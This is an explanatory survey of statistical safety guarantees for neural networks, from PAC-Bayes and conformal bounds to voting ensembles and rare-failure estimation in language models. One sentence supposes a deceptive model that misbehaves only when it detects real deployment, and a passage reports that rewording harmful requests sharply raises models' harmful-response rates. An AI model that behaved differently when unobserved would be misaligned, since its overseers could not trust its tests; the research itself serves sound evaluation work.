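The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q ‖ P) grows as training moves Q away from P. Its unit is the nat, equal to about 1.44 bits. If the training error is zero, the bound simplifies to

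r ≤ 1 − exp(−[KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(2√n/δ)]/n).

If n = 60,000 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is about 9.2. With a divergence of 500 nats, r is at most 1 − exp(−509.2/60,000), or about 0.85%. With zero divergence, the bound would be about 0.015%, but the network would then have zero error only if the prior already solved the task.

PAC-Bayes training minimises the bound directly. At each step, the program draws θ from Q and computes a smooth version of the error on a batch of examples. It then adjusts the centre and width of each bell curve to lower the bound. If the prior and posterior curves have the same width, moving a parameter's centre one standard deviation from its prior value adds half a nat to the KL divergence. A divergence of 500 nats therefore allows 1,000 parameters to move that far. Training keeps a parameter near its prior value unless moving it lowers the error enough to offset the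 added divergence.

If a million parameters each moved by one standard deviation, the divergence would be 500,000 nats and the bound would exceed 99.9%. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) calls a bound vacuous if it gives only a trivial limit, such as an error of at most 100%, and attributes vacuous bounds largely to the immense number of parameters.

The bound holds for every Q at once, so developers can search as widely as they like and still apply it to the Q they choose. The divergence takes the place of a correction for multiple candidates. If the prior gives 20 candidates equal weight and training picks one, the divergence is ln 20, the same amount that the earlier correction adds to ln(1/δ).

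For certification alone, held-out tests are usually better. About 350 held-out tests without a failure would give the same 0.85% bound at the same confidence, and they would use only 350 of the 60,000 training examples. Held-out tests also certify one fixed network, while the PAC-Bayes bound covers the average over Q. If developers draw θ once and keep it, that network may be worse than average. The chance that its failure probability exceeds ten times the average is at most 10%.

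### PAC-Bayes bounds for large models

Recent bounds for language models use compression to avoid vacuous results without making the parameters random. The developers keep a pretrained model fixed, train a very small update and store it in as few bits as possible. The prior gives each update a probability of roughly 2⁻ᵇ, where b is the number of bits needed to describe it. The divergence for one fixed update is then about b·ln 2 nats, however large the pretrained model is.

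*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) applies this to models that judge whether another model's answers are safe. One of the paper's updates to a judge with eight billion parameters has a single adjustable number for each of the judge's 32 layers. At two bits each, these numbers take 64 bits, but storing a separate scale for every layer takes another 512. Using one scale for all layers reduces the total from 576 bits to 80.

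The two descriptions take about 410 and 63 nats, including the extra bits that record the length of the code. With zero training error and n = 60,000, the shorter description would lower the bound from 0.70% to 0.12%. Real judges make errors on the training data, so their certificates are looser.

The shared scale gave the tightest certificate in all 40 combinations of five judges, four benchmarks and two measures of error. The size of the update affected the bounds more than the size of the pretrained model did. If developers try K configurations, they have to add log₂ K bits, rounded up, to the description, so choosing among 20 adds five bits.

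Lamb and colleagues' certificate covers the judge's errors, not those of the model it monitors. The certificate applies only while the monitored model, its settings and the distribution of prompts stay the same. The pretrained judge must also be independent of the certification data. This condition fails if the judge's earlier training included the benchmark used for certification, which may be hard to rule out when the benchmark is public.

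In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) bound the accuracy of models trained to generate answers that a program can check, such as in mathematics and coding. Their bound has to account for randomness in both the choice of prompts and the choice of each word. To separate the two, they rewrite the sampling as drawing random noise first, adding it to the score of every possible word and picking the word with the highest total. The answer is then a fixed function of the prompt, the noise and the parameter update, so a PAC-Bayes argument applies.

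The bound doesn't depend on how developers found the update. Zhu and colleagues therefore train a large update first, which makes learning easier, and then train a tiny one to imitate it. The tiny updates retained 84–97% of the performance of standard fine-tuning and were on average 14,796 times more compressible. The guaranteed accuracy was 9–51% above the pretrained model's accuracy and within 6–11% of the fine-tuned model's measured accuracy.

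These are the first informative bounds for this kind of training at a billion parameters, but they are far too loose for rare failures. For m prompts and a b-bit update, the gap between measured and guaranteed accuracy is at least

√((b·ln 2 + 2·ln b + ln(2/δ))/(2m)).

With b = 100, m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the gap is 6.4 percentage points even if the model answers every training prompt correctly. The kl form would give less than 1% in that case, because it is tighter when the training error is near zero.

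### Adjusting one setting instead of every parameter

A guarantee is easier to obtain when training has finished and developers have only one number left to choose. Suppose an insulin device subtracts a margin λ from every dose its network recommends, and experts have recorded the highest safe dose in 9,999 past cases. A larger margin can only reduce the number of overdoses, but it leaves more patients with too little insulin.

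Conformal risk control chooses the smallest λ for which

(total loss in the n cases + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

B is the largest possible loss in one case, and α is the target. An overdose counts as a loss of 1, so B = 1. For α = 0.1%, the rule allows at most nine overdoses, since (9 + 1)/10,000 = 0.1%. If past and future cases come from the same distribution, the expected loss in the next case is at most α.

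This expectation averages over the past cases as well as the next one, so for a particular set of 9,999 past cases, the true failure rate may be above the target. If the margin can take any value, the rate exceeds 0.1% for about 46% of such sets, and 0.157% for 5% of them. Conformal risk control therefore suits developers who repeat the procedure for many devices and care about the average. It is less suitable for a single device that must meet its limit.

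Learn-then-Test provides a bound with confidence 1 − δ instead. Developers list the possible settings in advance and test whether the data rule out a failure rate above α for each one. With 20 settings, δ = 5% and the correction for testing multiple settings, a setting passes only if it has at most one overdose in the 9,999 cases.

Learn-then-Test can relax this limit by testing the settings in a fixed order, from most to least cautious, and stopping at the first that fails. It can then accept an unsafe setting only if the first unsafe one passes its test, which happens with a probability of at most 5%. The tests need no further correction, so a setting can pass with up to four overdoses. Learn-then-Test also works when a more cautious setting doesn't always reduce the loss.

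Standard conformal risk control requires that the loss never rise as the setting becomes more cautious. The share of false claims in a medical answer can violate this, because removing doubtful claims can also remove true ones and so raise the share that are false. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to such losses by accepting a setting only if every more cautious setting also meets the target. The guarantee depends on the loss changing smoothly with the setting, and on the chosen setting not changing much when one data point changes.

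They also use it to limit how far a newly trained model can differ from an older one known to be safe. If no response is more than β times as likely under the new model as under the old, the new model's failure probability is at most β times the old one's. With β = 2, a rate of 10⁻⁴ could rise to at most 2 × 10⁻⁴. Past responses from the old model often justify a larger β than this worst-case bound does. The program weights each past response by the ratio of its probability under the new model to its probability under the old, uses these weights to estimate the new model's failures, and then finds how large β can be.

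At deployment, the system generates responses and rejects some at random so that the rest stay within the limit. Developers can change the limit without retraining, but a strict one can require the system to generate many responses for each one it uses. Prinster and colleagues warn against simply estimating every version's risk and choosing the least cautious one that looks safe, because this favours versions whose estimated risk is too low by chance.

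### Guarantees that depend on the number of design choices

Scenario optimisation extends the idea from one adjustable number to several. Developers collect n examples, called scenarios, and find the best design that meets the specification in all of them. If the problem is convex and has d adjustable numbers, at most d scenarios determine the design. Removing any of the others would leave it unchanged, so they act almost like held-out tests.

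With 10,000 scenarios and one adjustable number, the failure probability is at most 0.03% at 95% confidence, the same bound as from 10,000 held-out tests without a failure. The bound rises to 0.09% with five adjustable numbers and about 1.2% with 100. With more adjustable numbers than scenarios, this formula gives no useful bound.

*A scenario optimization approach to reliability-based and risk-based design* (2021) allows the design to violate its constraints in some scenarios but limits how severe the violations are. This reduces the influence of outliers. The guarantee depends on the amount of data and the complexity of the design. It holds for any constraint that is convex in the design parameters, even if the constraint depends on the uncertain conditions in a complicated way.

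A neural network's output is generally not a convex function of all its parameters, so the guarantee doesn't cover ordinary training. Developers could still use it for a small part of a system, such as the weights of a linear last layer or a few limits on the output, provided they trained the other layers on different data.

### Safe draws from a Bayesian neural network

A Bayesian neural network also has random parameters, but its posterior comes from Bayes' rule and expresses which values of θ are plausible given the data. Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, define its safety on a set of inputs T as

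P_safe = Pr[f(x) meets the specification for every x in T], for θ drawn from the posterior.

P_safe can differ greatly from 1 − p, where p is the failure probability. If every possible θ fails on one input in a thousand, no draw is safe on all of T, so P_safe = 0 even though p is only 0.1%. If instead 1% of draws fail on every input and the rest never fail, P_safe rises to 99%, but p also rises, to 1%. For inputs in T, p can never exceed 1 − P_safe.

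To bound P_safe from below, Wicker and colleagues choose small boxes of parameter values and pass each box through the network together with the whole input set. If interval or linear bounds prove every output safe, the box's posterior probability counts towards the bound. The method checked key properties of collision-avoidance networks with about 5,000 parameters in under a second. With adversarial training, it also gave useful certificates for a traffic sign classifier with 471,000 parameters.

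Many Bayesian networks average the outputs of many draws before deciding, rather than using a single draw, so Wicker and colleagues also bound this averaged decision. For one speed-limit sign, they proved that the average probability of the correct class stayed at or above 0.81 when every colour value could change by up to 2/255.

Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021) point out in *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks* that even a high P_safe may be too low for a large fleet. A bell curve also gives some probability to arbitrarily extreme parameters, so most Bayesian networks can produce an unsafe draw. Their method finds a box around the average parameters in which every network is provably safe, and the system rejects any draw outside it.

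For a controller, the proof has to cover every later state as well as the next action. Lechner and colleagues train a second network to mark a set of states that includes every starting state, excludes every dangerous one and cannot be left under any controller in the box. A solver checks these conditions, and any counterexample it finds becomes training data for the second network. If the check succeeds and the model of the system's motion is right, the controller is safe indefinitely, even if the posterior describes the evidence poorly.

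## Redundant networks and the option to abstain

A system can fail less often than any single network in it if the networks tend to fail on different inputs. Suppose an insulin pump runs two networks and gives the smaller of their two doses. The pump then gives an overdose only when both doses are too high for the same input. If each network's dose is too high once in a thousand uses and the failures are independent, both are too high once in a million uses.

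But failures often have a common cause, such as a faulty glucose sensor that gives both networks wrong readings. If 5% of each network's failures come from causes that affect both, the networks fail together from these causes at a rate of 0.05 × 10⁻³ = 5 × 10⁻⁵. Independent failures that happen to coincide add only about 10⁻⁶. The total is about fifty times what it would be if all failures were independent, and adding a third network with the same sensor would barely lower it.

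Taking the smaller dose also makes a dose that is too small about twice as likely, because either network can now cause one. A majority vote among three networks avoids this trade-off. If each network fails independently with probability 10⁻³, at least two fail together in about three uses per million.

Networks can fail together even if they share no parts, because some inputs are harder than others. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the chance of joint failure as

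p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B),

where θ_A and θ_B are the chances that each system fails on a given input, and the covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each network fails on a tenth of those and on no others. Each then fails once in a thousand uses, but both fail on 1% × 10% × 10% = 10⁻⁴ of inputs, a hundred times the product of their failure rates.

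### Neurons that fail at random

Hardware faults come closest to being independent. In *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit*, El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019) study chips on which each neuron is a physical component that can crash and output zero. They call a network (ε, δ)-fault tolerant if the probability that crashes raise its loss by ε or more is at most δ.

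If each neuron in a layer crashes with probability p, the average error in the output is about p times the sum of the neurons' individual effects, and the variance is about p times the sum of the squared effects. Suppose the output is the average of 1,000 neurons that each return 1, and p = 0.001. Crashes lower the output by 0.001 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.001. If the output depended on one neuron alone, the average loss would be the same, but the output would fail completely once in a thousand uses.

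El-Mhamdi and colleagues use these formulas to design a regulariser, a term in the training loss that makes the network more tolerant of crashes. Lowering the variance means spreading the computation across neurons so that no single neuron has a large effect. The formulas assume that crashes are rare, that layers have at least about 100 neurons, and that neighbouring neurons compute similar functions. They also require a smooth network, which excludes ReLU.

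Their algorithm also takes the median output of several copies of the network. If crashes push each copy's output too far off 10% of the time, the median of nine copies is too far off about 0.09% of the time. But all nine copies have the same θ, so they share every mistake the network learned in training.

### Programs written separately

To avoid shared design mistakes, engineers have asked separate teams to write the same program and combined the outputs by vote. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system from the same specification. Each program had to pass 200 random tests and then ran on a million more.

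Six programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently, two or more should have failed together on about 126 tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, including two on which eight programs failed at once. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson describe did not come from the specification. For example, more than one student handled one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a line and forgot the other.

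*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs that AI coding agents had written in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the programs shared a bug that made them compute the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

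Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million tests, from 387 for one program to 131 for a vote among three. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, the average would have fallen to about 0.3. One program, with 10,469 failures, accounted for more than half of the original average, and two better programs can outvote it. Of all possible groups of three, 68% never failed. The rest failed about 416 times each, apparently because two of their members shared a bug.

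Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems and twelve language models. A vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, the vote achieved only 24% of that gain. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. The programs' failures also coincided more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, where a backup would be most useful.

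### Language models that share mistakes

Developers also ask several language models the same question and take the most common answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even if they came from different companies.

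Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied models that judge which of two responses is better. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much statistical information as

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. The table gives results for 400 pairs of responses.

| Judges | Number | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
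|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT, Claude and Grok erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. On a second data set, about safety, their majority vote was right 68% of the time, slightly less often than the average judge. The mixed group's errors were the most independent, but its weaker members made its vote less accurate than that of the three best models.

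A vote can also discard a correct answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Models that take images as well as text have the same problem. *Hidden Clones* (2026) estimates that 17 of them are equivalent to fewer than three independent voters.

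No method of choosing among the models' answers can succeed when all of them are wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports that all 67 models missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. Some of these misses may be errors in the answer key, which would look the same in the data.

Chen also proves that this rate cannot be calculated from correlations between pairs of models. Suppose three networks each fail on 2% of inputs, and each pair fails together on 1%. All three might fail together on the same 1%, and each might fail alone on a separate 1%. A majority vote then fails on 1% of inputs. Alternatively, each pair might fail together on a different 1%, with no input on which all three fail. The vote then fails on 3%, although a selector that always picked a correct network would never fail. Developers therefore need to test the whole combination,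 including the rule that combines the answers.

### A large network beside a small one that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case where multiplying two probabilities is valid. They pair a complex system A, which fails with probability p_A per use, with a system B simple enough to be perfect, meaning it never causes a safety failure. Either can put the whole system into a safe state. Their example is the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where a program of about 100,000 lines and a much simpler hard-wired circuit can each shut down the reactor.

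Let q_B be the probability that B is imperfect. If B is perfect, it always steps in when A fails, so the whole system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. In the worst case, an imperfect B fails every time A does. This gives

Pr[system fails] ≤ p_A × q_B.

The multiplication is valid because whether B has a fault doesn't depend on the current input. A hard input may make A fail, but it doesn't change the chance that B has a fault.

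With p_A = 10⁻³ and q_B = 1%, the bound is 10⁻⁵. The chance of ever seeing a joint failure is at most 1%, however long the system runs, but if B does have a fault, the system may fail as often as once in a thousand uses. By contrast, an ordinary failure rate of 10⁻⁵ would almost certainly produce a failure within a million independent uses.

In the insulin pump, A could be a large network that takes meals, exercise and past glucose levels as input. B could be a small verified network, or an ordinary program, that blocks any dose above a limit. Suppose A has passed 3,000 tests, enough to support p_A ≤ 10⁻³. Adding a B with q_B = 1% would improve the bound as much as another 297,000 failure-free tests of A. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of q_B between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible after thorough analysis. Verifiers can already prove or disprove many properties of networks with a few thousand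 parameters, so verifying B is practical even when A is far too large to verify.

A proof about B does not make q_B zero, because the specification or the verifier may be wrong. Both systems may also depend on the same sensor or share a misunderstanding of what is dangerous. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for common causes, so the bound becomes about C + p_A × q_B. They suggest C = 10⁻⁵, which raises the total in the example to 2 × 10⁻⁵. Reducing both p_A and q_B to 10⁻⁴ would lower their product to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be about 10⁻⁵.

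An incident in 2005 shows how a common cause can defeat a backup. Two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped for lack of fuel, although other tanks held plenty. The aircraft had two fuel computers, both with known faults, and used the one rated healthier. That computer could not send its commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning system passed on its alarms only if both fuel computers had failed.

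The values of p_A and q_B also depend partly on judgement. If A fails in testing, engineers may suspect that they have misunderstood the task and lose confidence in B too. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues note in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* that this dependence between beliefs remains. Engineers can handle it cautiously by multiplying the two bounds and adding the probabilities that each bound is wrong. If they are 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that q_B is too, they can be at least 85% confident that the product is below 10⁻⁸.

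Finally, B can act when it shouldn't. A reactor that shuts down needlessly costs money, but a pump that wrongly withholds insulin can harm the patient. Developers have to count these failures separately, since the bound doesn't include them.

### Ensembles that avoid dangerous confusions

Ordinary training treats all misclassifications alike. If a car reads a 30 km/h sign as 20 km/h, it drives too slowly, but if it reads 130 km/h, it may kill someone. Alpizar Santana (2022), in *Risk-Aware Neural Network Ensembles*, a thesis from the University of York, takes this difference into account when training and combining classifiers. Experts first state how often each class occurs, how serious each confusion would be and how much risk is acceptable. The method then has four steps:

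1. Train several classifiers in the ordinary way.
2. Measure how often they make each confusion, and mark those whose risk is too high.
3. Train more classifiers, each with a loss that penalises one or a few of the marked confusions more heavily.
4. Search for the best combinations of old and new classifiers.

The search uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate ensembles and repeatedly mixes and alters them to create new ones. It favours ensembles that no other candidate beats on both ordinary performance and risk.

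Suppose the penalty is 1,000 points for reading a 30 sign as 130 and 1 point for reading it as 20. A classifier that makes the first error on 0.1% of signs and the second on 1% has an average penalty of 1.01 points. Another that makes them on 0.01% and 5% of signs has an average penalty of 0.15 points, although it is wrong more than four times as often.

Alpizar Santana tested the method on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs, and found that mixing ordinary and risk-aware classifiers gave better ensembles. The thesis also extends the method to detecting objects in video. A simulated vehicle crashed less often when it switched to a different ensemble on entering a new type of area. *Mitigating Risk in Neural Network Classifiers* (Alpizar Santana, Calinescu and Paterson, 2023), a short paper written before the thesis was finished, described the approach as work in progress.

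The networks in these ensembles are not guaranteed to make independent errors, and the risk scores depend on the experts' ratings. The search also compares many candidates, so developers need fresh data to measure the risk of the one they choose.

### Answering only when confident

Another way to reduce failures is to let a network abstain. Serban's *Designing Safety Critical Software Systems to Manage Inherent Uncertainty* describes systems that reject a network's output, or delay a decision, until the network's confidence is high enough. Developers set a threshold, and the system answers only if the confidence score reaches it. The system's coverage is the share of inputs it answers. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, but also lowers the error rate among the answers if wrong answers tend to have low scores.

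The table shows an invented example with 10,000 cases. When the network abstains, a fallback such as a doctor or a simpler program takes over. The last two columns count wrong answers from the network and the fallback together.

| Threshold | Coverage | Network's wrong answers | Error rate among its answers | Total failures if the fallback fails 1% of the time | Total failures if it fails 5% of the time |
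|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 200 | 2% | 200 | 200 |
| 0.90 | 95% | 40 | 0.42% | 45 | 65 |
| 0.99 | 80% | 4 | 0.05% | 24 | 104 |

The stricter threshold gives the fewest failures with the better fallback, but with the worse one it gives more failures than the looser threshold, because the network hands over too many cases it would have answered correctly. Methods such as Learn-then-Test can set the threshold with a statistical guarantee, but no threshold catches a wrong answer with a very high score. Serban warns that even small shifts in the input distribution can make networks unreliable, so a threshold that worked in testing may let more errors through in use.

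Two systems can also abstain when they disagree. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway that turned its signals red if two programs gave different results. This catches every failure except those in which both programs give the same wrong answer. Such failures are common among language models. In the test on Colombian law, models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

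Abstention also requires a safe fallback. Stopping is a safe fallback for a train but not for an aircraft in flight. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps and disconnected if their outputs differed too much, and the crew had backup procedures for landing safely without slats or flaps. An insulin pump can withhold a dose for a few minutes while it takes another reading, but a patient who gets no insulin for a day may be in danger. The fallback's failure rate should be estimated from cases where the network abstains, since a doctor, for example, is likely to find these harder than average too.

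## Estimating rare failures in language models

A small verified network can serve as a backup, but nobody can verify a large language model in the same way, partly because of its size. A proof would also need a stated set of inputs, a fixed function and a formal specification. A language model's input is whatever text a user types, its outputs are random samples, and "harmful" has no formal definition.

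The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* suggests a partial substitute for a formal definition of failure. To formalise "writes buggy code", developers can give each output to a second model, ask whether the code contains bugs, and count a "yes" as a failure. A proof remains infeasible because a verifier would have to analyse two large models instead of one, but developers can still run both models and count the failures.

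Estimating a failure probability by counting failures takes many samples when failures are rare. If each of n samples fails with a small probability p, the number of failures has a mean of np and a standard deviation of about √(np). The relative error of the estimate is therefore about 1/√(np), so an error of 10% requires around 100 failures, or around 100 million samples when p = 10⁻⁶.

### Rare prompts and rare responses

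Let r(c) be the chance that a response to the prompt c fails. The overall failure probability p is the average of r(c) over the distribution of prompts. Some researchers fix the prompt and estimate r(c). Others draw prompts at random and make the model always choose its most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). Each prompt then has only one possible response, so r(c) is 0 or 1, and p is the share of prompts whose response fails.

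These two kinds of test can give very different impressions of the same model. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. A judge model scored the responses. The table shows the share of requests that received at least one response labelled harmful.

| Model | Always choosing the most probable token | 10,000 random samples per request |
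|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

### Low probability estimation

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set out the general problem for the Alignment Research Center. Given a model M, an exactly specified input distribution and a yes-or-no test C on the output, the task is to estimate

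p = Pr[C(M(x)) = 1]

with far fewer samples than counting would need. They studied a simple case in which M always chooses its most probable next token, and a "failure" means choosing one particular token. The models had one, two or four layers. The inputs came from eight distributions, such as random English words or fragments of Python code, with each token drawn independently.

To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each distribution. They then selected up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and allowed each estimation method about 65,000 runs. Direct sampling with that many runs would almost always find no failures.

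Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, called the proposal, in which failures are more common. Let P(x) be the probability of x under the original distribution and Q(x) its probability under the proposal, and let F(x) be 1 if x causes a failure and 0 otherwise. Multiplying and dividing by Q(x) gives

p = Σ P(x)·F(x) = Σ Q(x)·[P(x)/Q(x)]·F(x).

The last sum is the average of F(x)·P(x)/Q(x) over inputs drawn from Q. To estimate p, developers can therefore sample from Q, give each failure the weight P(x)/Q(x), and divide the total weight by the number of samples. If Q can produce every failure-causing input that P can, the estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions equals p.

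Suppose a model fails only when a prompt contains two particular words, each of which appears independently in one prompt in a thousand. Its failure probability p is then 10⁻⁶. A proposal that independently includes each word half the time makes the model fail on a quarter of samples, and each failure has a weight of 10⁻⁶/0.25 = 4 × 10⁻⁶. If 250 of 1,000 samples fail, the estimate is 250 × 4 × 10⁻⁶/1,000 = 10⁻⁶. A relative error of 10% takes about 300 samples, compared with 100 million for direct sampling.

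Suppose the model also fails on a second type of prompt, which makes up nine in a million ordinary prompts but only one in a million samples from the proposal. The true p is 10⁻⁵. In 99.9% of runs with 1,000 samples, no prompt of the second type appears, and the estimate is about 10⁻⁶, ten times too low. In the other 0.1%, one such prompt with a weight of 9 adds 0.009 to the estimate, making it about 900 times too high. The average over all runs still equals p. A typical run shows no sign of the error, because its weights are all equal and its estimate looks precise.

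Wu and Hilton tried two proposals. One raises the probability of each token according to its average effect on the target token's score. The other takes a random walk through possible inputs, replacing one token at a time, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter only together.

### Extrapolating from activations

Importance sampling works only if the proposal finds failures. The Alignment Research Center gives the extreme example of a model that uses the SHA-256 hash function to scramble its input into a 256-bit code. Finding an input that produces a particular code is infeasible, but the probability of getting that code is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. A deceptive model that misbehaves only when it detects real deployment might pose a similar problem if testers cannot reproduce the signs it relies on.

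Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and calculates how often that distribution would produce a failure. The simplest version measures how far the target token's score lies below the highest score on each input and fits a bell curve to these gaps. A second version, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), splits the values just before the output layer into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. It can therefore combine the first part from any input with the second part from any other, so 65,536 inputs give about 4.3 billion combinations.

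Recombining the two parts helps if a failure requires both to be unusual. When they contribute equally, finding a failure with a probability of 10⁻⁸ takes about 10⁴ real inputs instead of 10⁸. If only one part matters, recombining them does not help.

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate p̂ of a true probability p using the Itakura–Saito loss, p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1. A loss of 1.5 corresponds to an estimate about four times too low or eleven times too high. The table shows average losses, and lower values are better.

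| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling had the lowest loss at every model size, and the random walk did best on the largest model, where combinations of tokens probably matter more. QLD improved with a larger compute budget, but its loss levelled off above those of the sampling methods, so its assumption of independence must be wrong. Wu and Hilton nevertheless favour further work on activation-based estimates, partly because a developer could train a model to lower such an estimate without examples of the failure. They also acknowledge that their test was artificial, since a simple filter could block a single unwanted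 token.

### How the score changes the winner

The Itakura–Saito loss is infinite when an estimate is zero, which happens often with importance sampling. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have those probabilities in practice. Their replacement is

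loss = ∫ (t − p)/(t + ε)^α dt, from t = p to t = p̂.

This is a proper scoring rule, so reporting the true probability always gives the lowest loss. A small positive ε keeps the loss finite when p̂ = 0. The parameter α sets how heavily underestimates are penalised relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low gets about the same loss as one ten times too high. At α = 2, with ε = 0, the formula becomes the Itakura–Saito loss, which penalises the low estimate almost five times as much as the high one.

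Parulekar and Liu also tested a new estimator based on splitting, which breaks a small probability into a product of larger ones. It starts with random activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them and repeats. If six rounds each keep a tenth of the activations, the estimate is 0.1⁶ = 10⁻⁶.

On the same benchmark, splitting had the lowest loss for the one-layer and four-layer models when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, and it roughly tied with QLD for the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, QLD beat splitting because QLD tends to overestimate. A developer worried about catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer that bias, but one with a limited budget for investigating alarms might not.

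The rarest cases are hard to score by any method. At a true probability of 10⁻⁹, even 4.3 billion runs contain only about four failures, so the reference value has a relative error of 48%. The new estimator can also count activations that no real text would produce.

Splitting can also work directly on prompts, without access to the model's internals. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used it in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* to estimate how often twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, give extremely long responses. They needed as few as 200 evaluations. The estimated probabilities varied substantially with the artificial distribution that supplied the prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as failure rates in deployment.

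### Reweighting responses to one prompt

Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to responses instead of prompts. They sample k responses y₁, …, y_k to the prompt c from a proposal model that gives harmful responses more often than the target model, and calculate

r̂(c) = (1/k)·Σ [P(yᵢ|c)/Q(yᵢ|c)]·h(yᵢ),

where P and Q are the response's probabilities under the target and proposal models, and h is 1 if the judge labels the response harmful. Each ratio is a product over all the tokens in the response, so small differences accumulate. If the target gives each of 200 tokens 3% less probability than the proposal does, the response's weight is only about 0.002. A good proposal therefore has to fail often while otherwise staying close to the target.

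With 1,000 samples per request, the estimates generally agreed with counts from 10,000 direct samples. Across their tests, Angell and colleagues report that the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and that it estimated probabilities around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples. The comparison with direct counts left out requests for which direct sampling had found no failure, so it provides little evidence about the accuracy of much smaller estimates, some of which were below 10⁻¹¹.

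They also asked another model to reword each request 25 times without trying to defeat the target's safeguards. Rewording often changed r(c) by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful response was about one in a million, but the worst rewording raised it to 19%. An accurate estimate for one prompt can therefore be far from the failure rate when users word the same request differently.

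### Copying promising partial responses

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) generate many responses from the original model instead of using a proposal model. They pause at intervals to sort the unfinished texts into groups, then copy texts in small groups and drop some from large ones so that each group gets about the same number of continuations. They also adjust the texts' weights to keep each group's total weight the same.

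Suppose 100 unfinished responses each have a weight of 0.01, and two of them look likely to turn harmful. The program replaces these two with 50 copies that share their total weight of 0.02, or 0.0004 each, and reduces the other 98 to 50 with a weight of 0.0196 each. If five of the 50 copies end in failure and none of the other responses do, the estimated probability of failure is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002.

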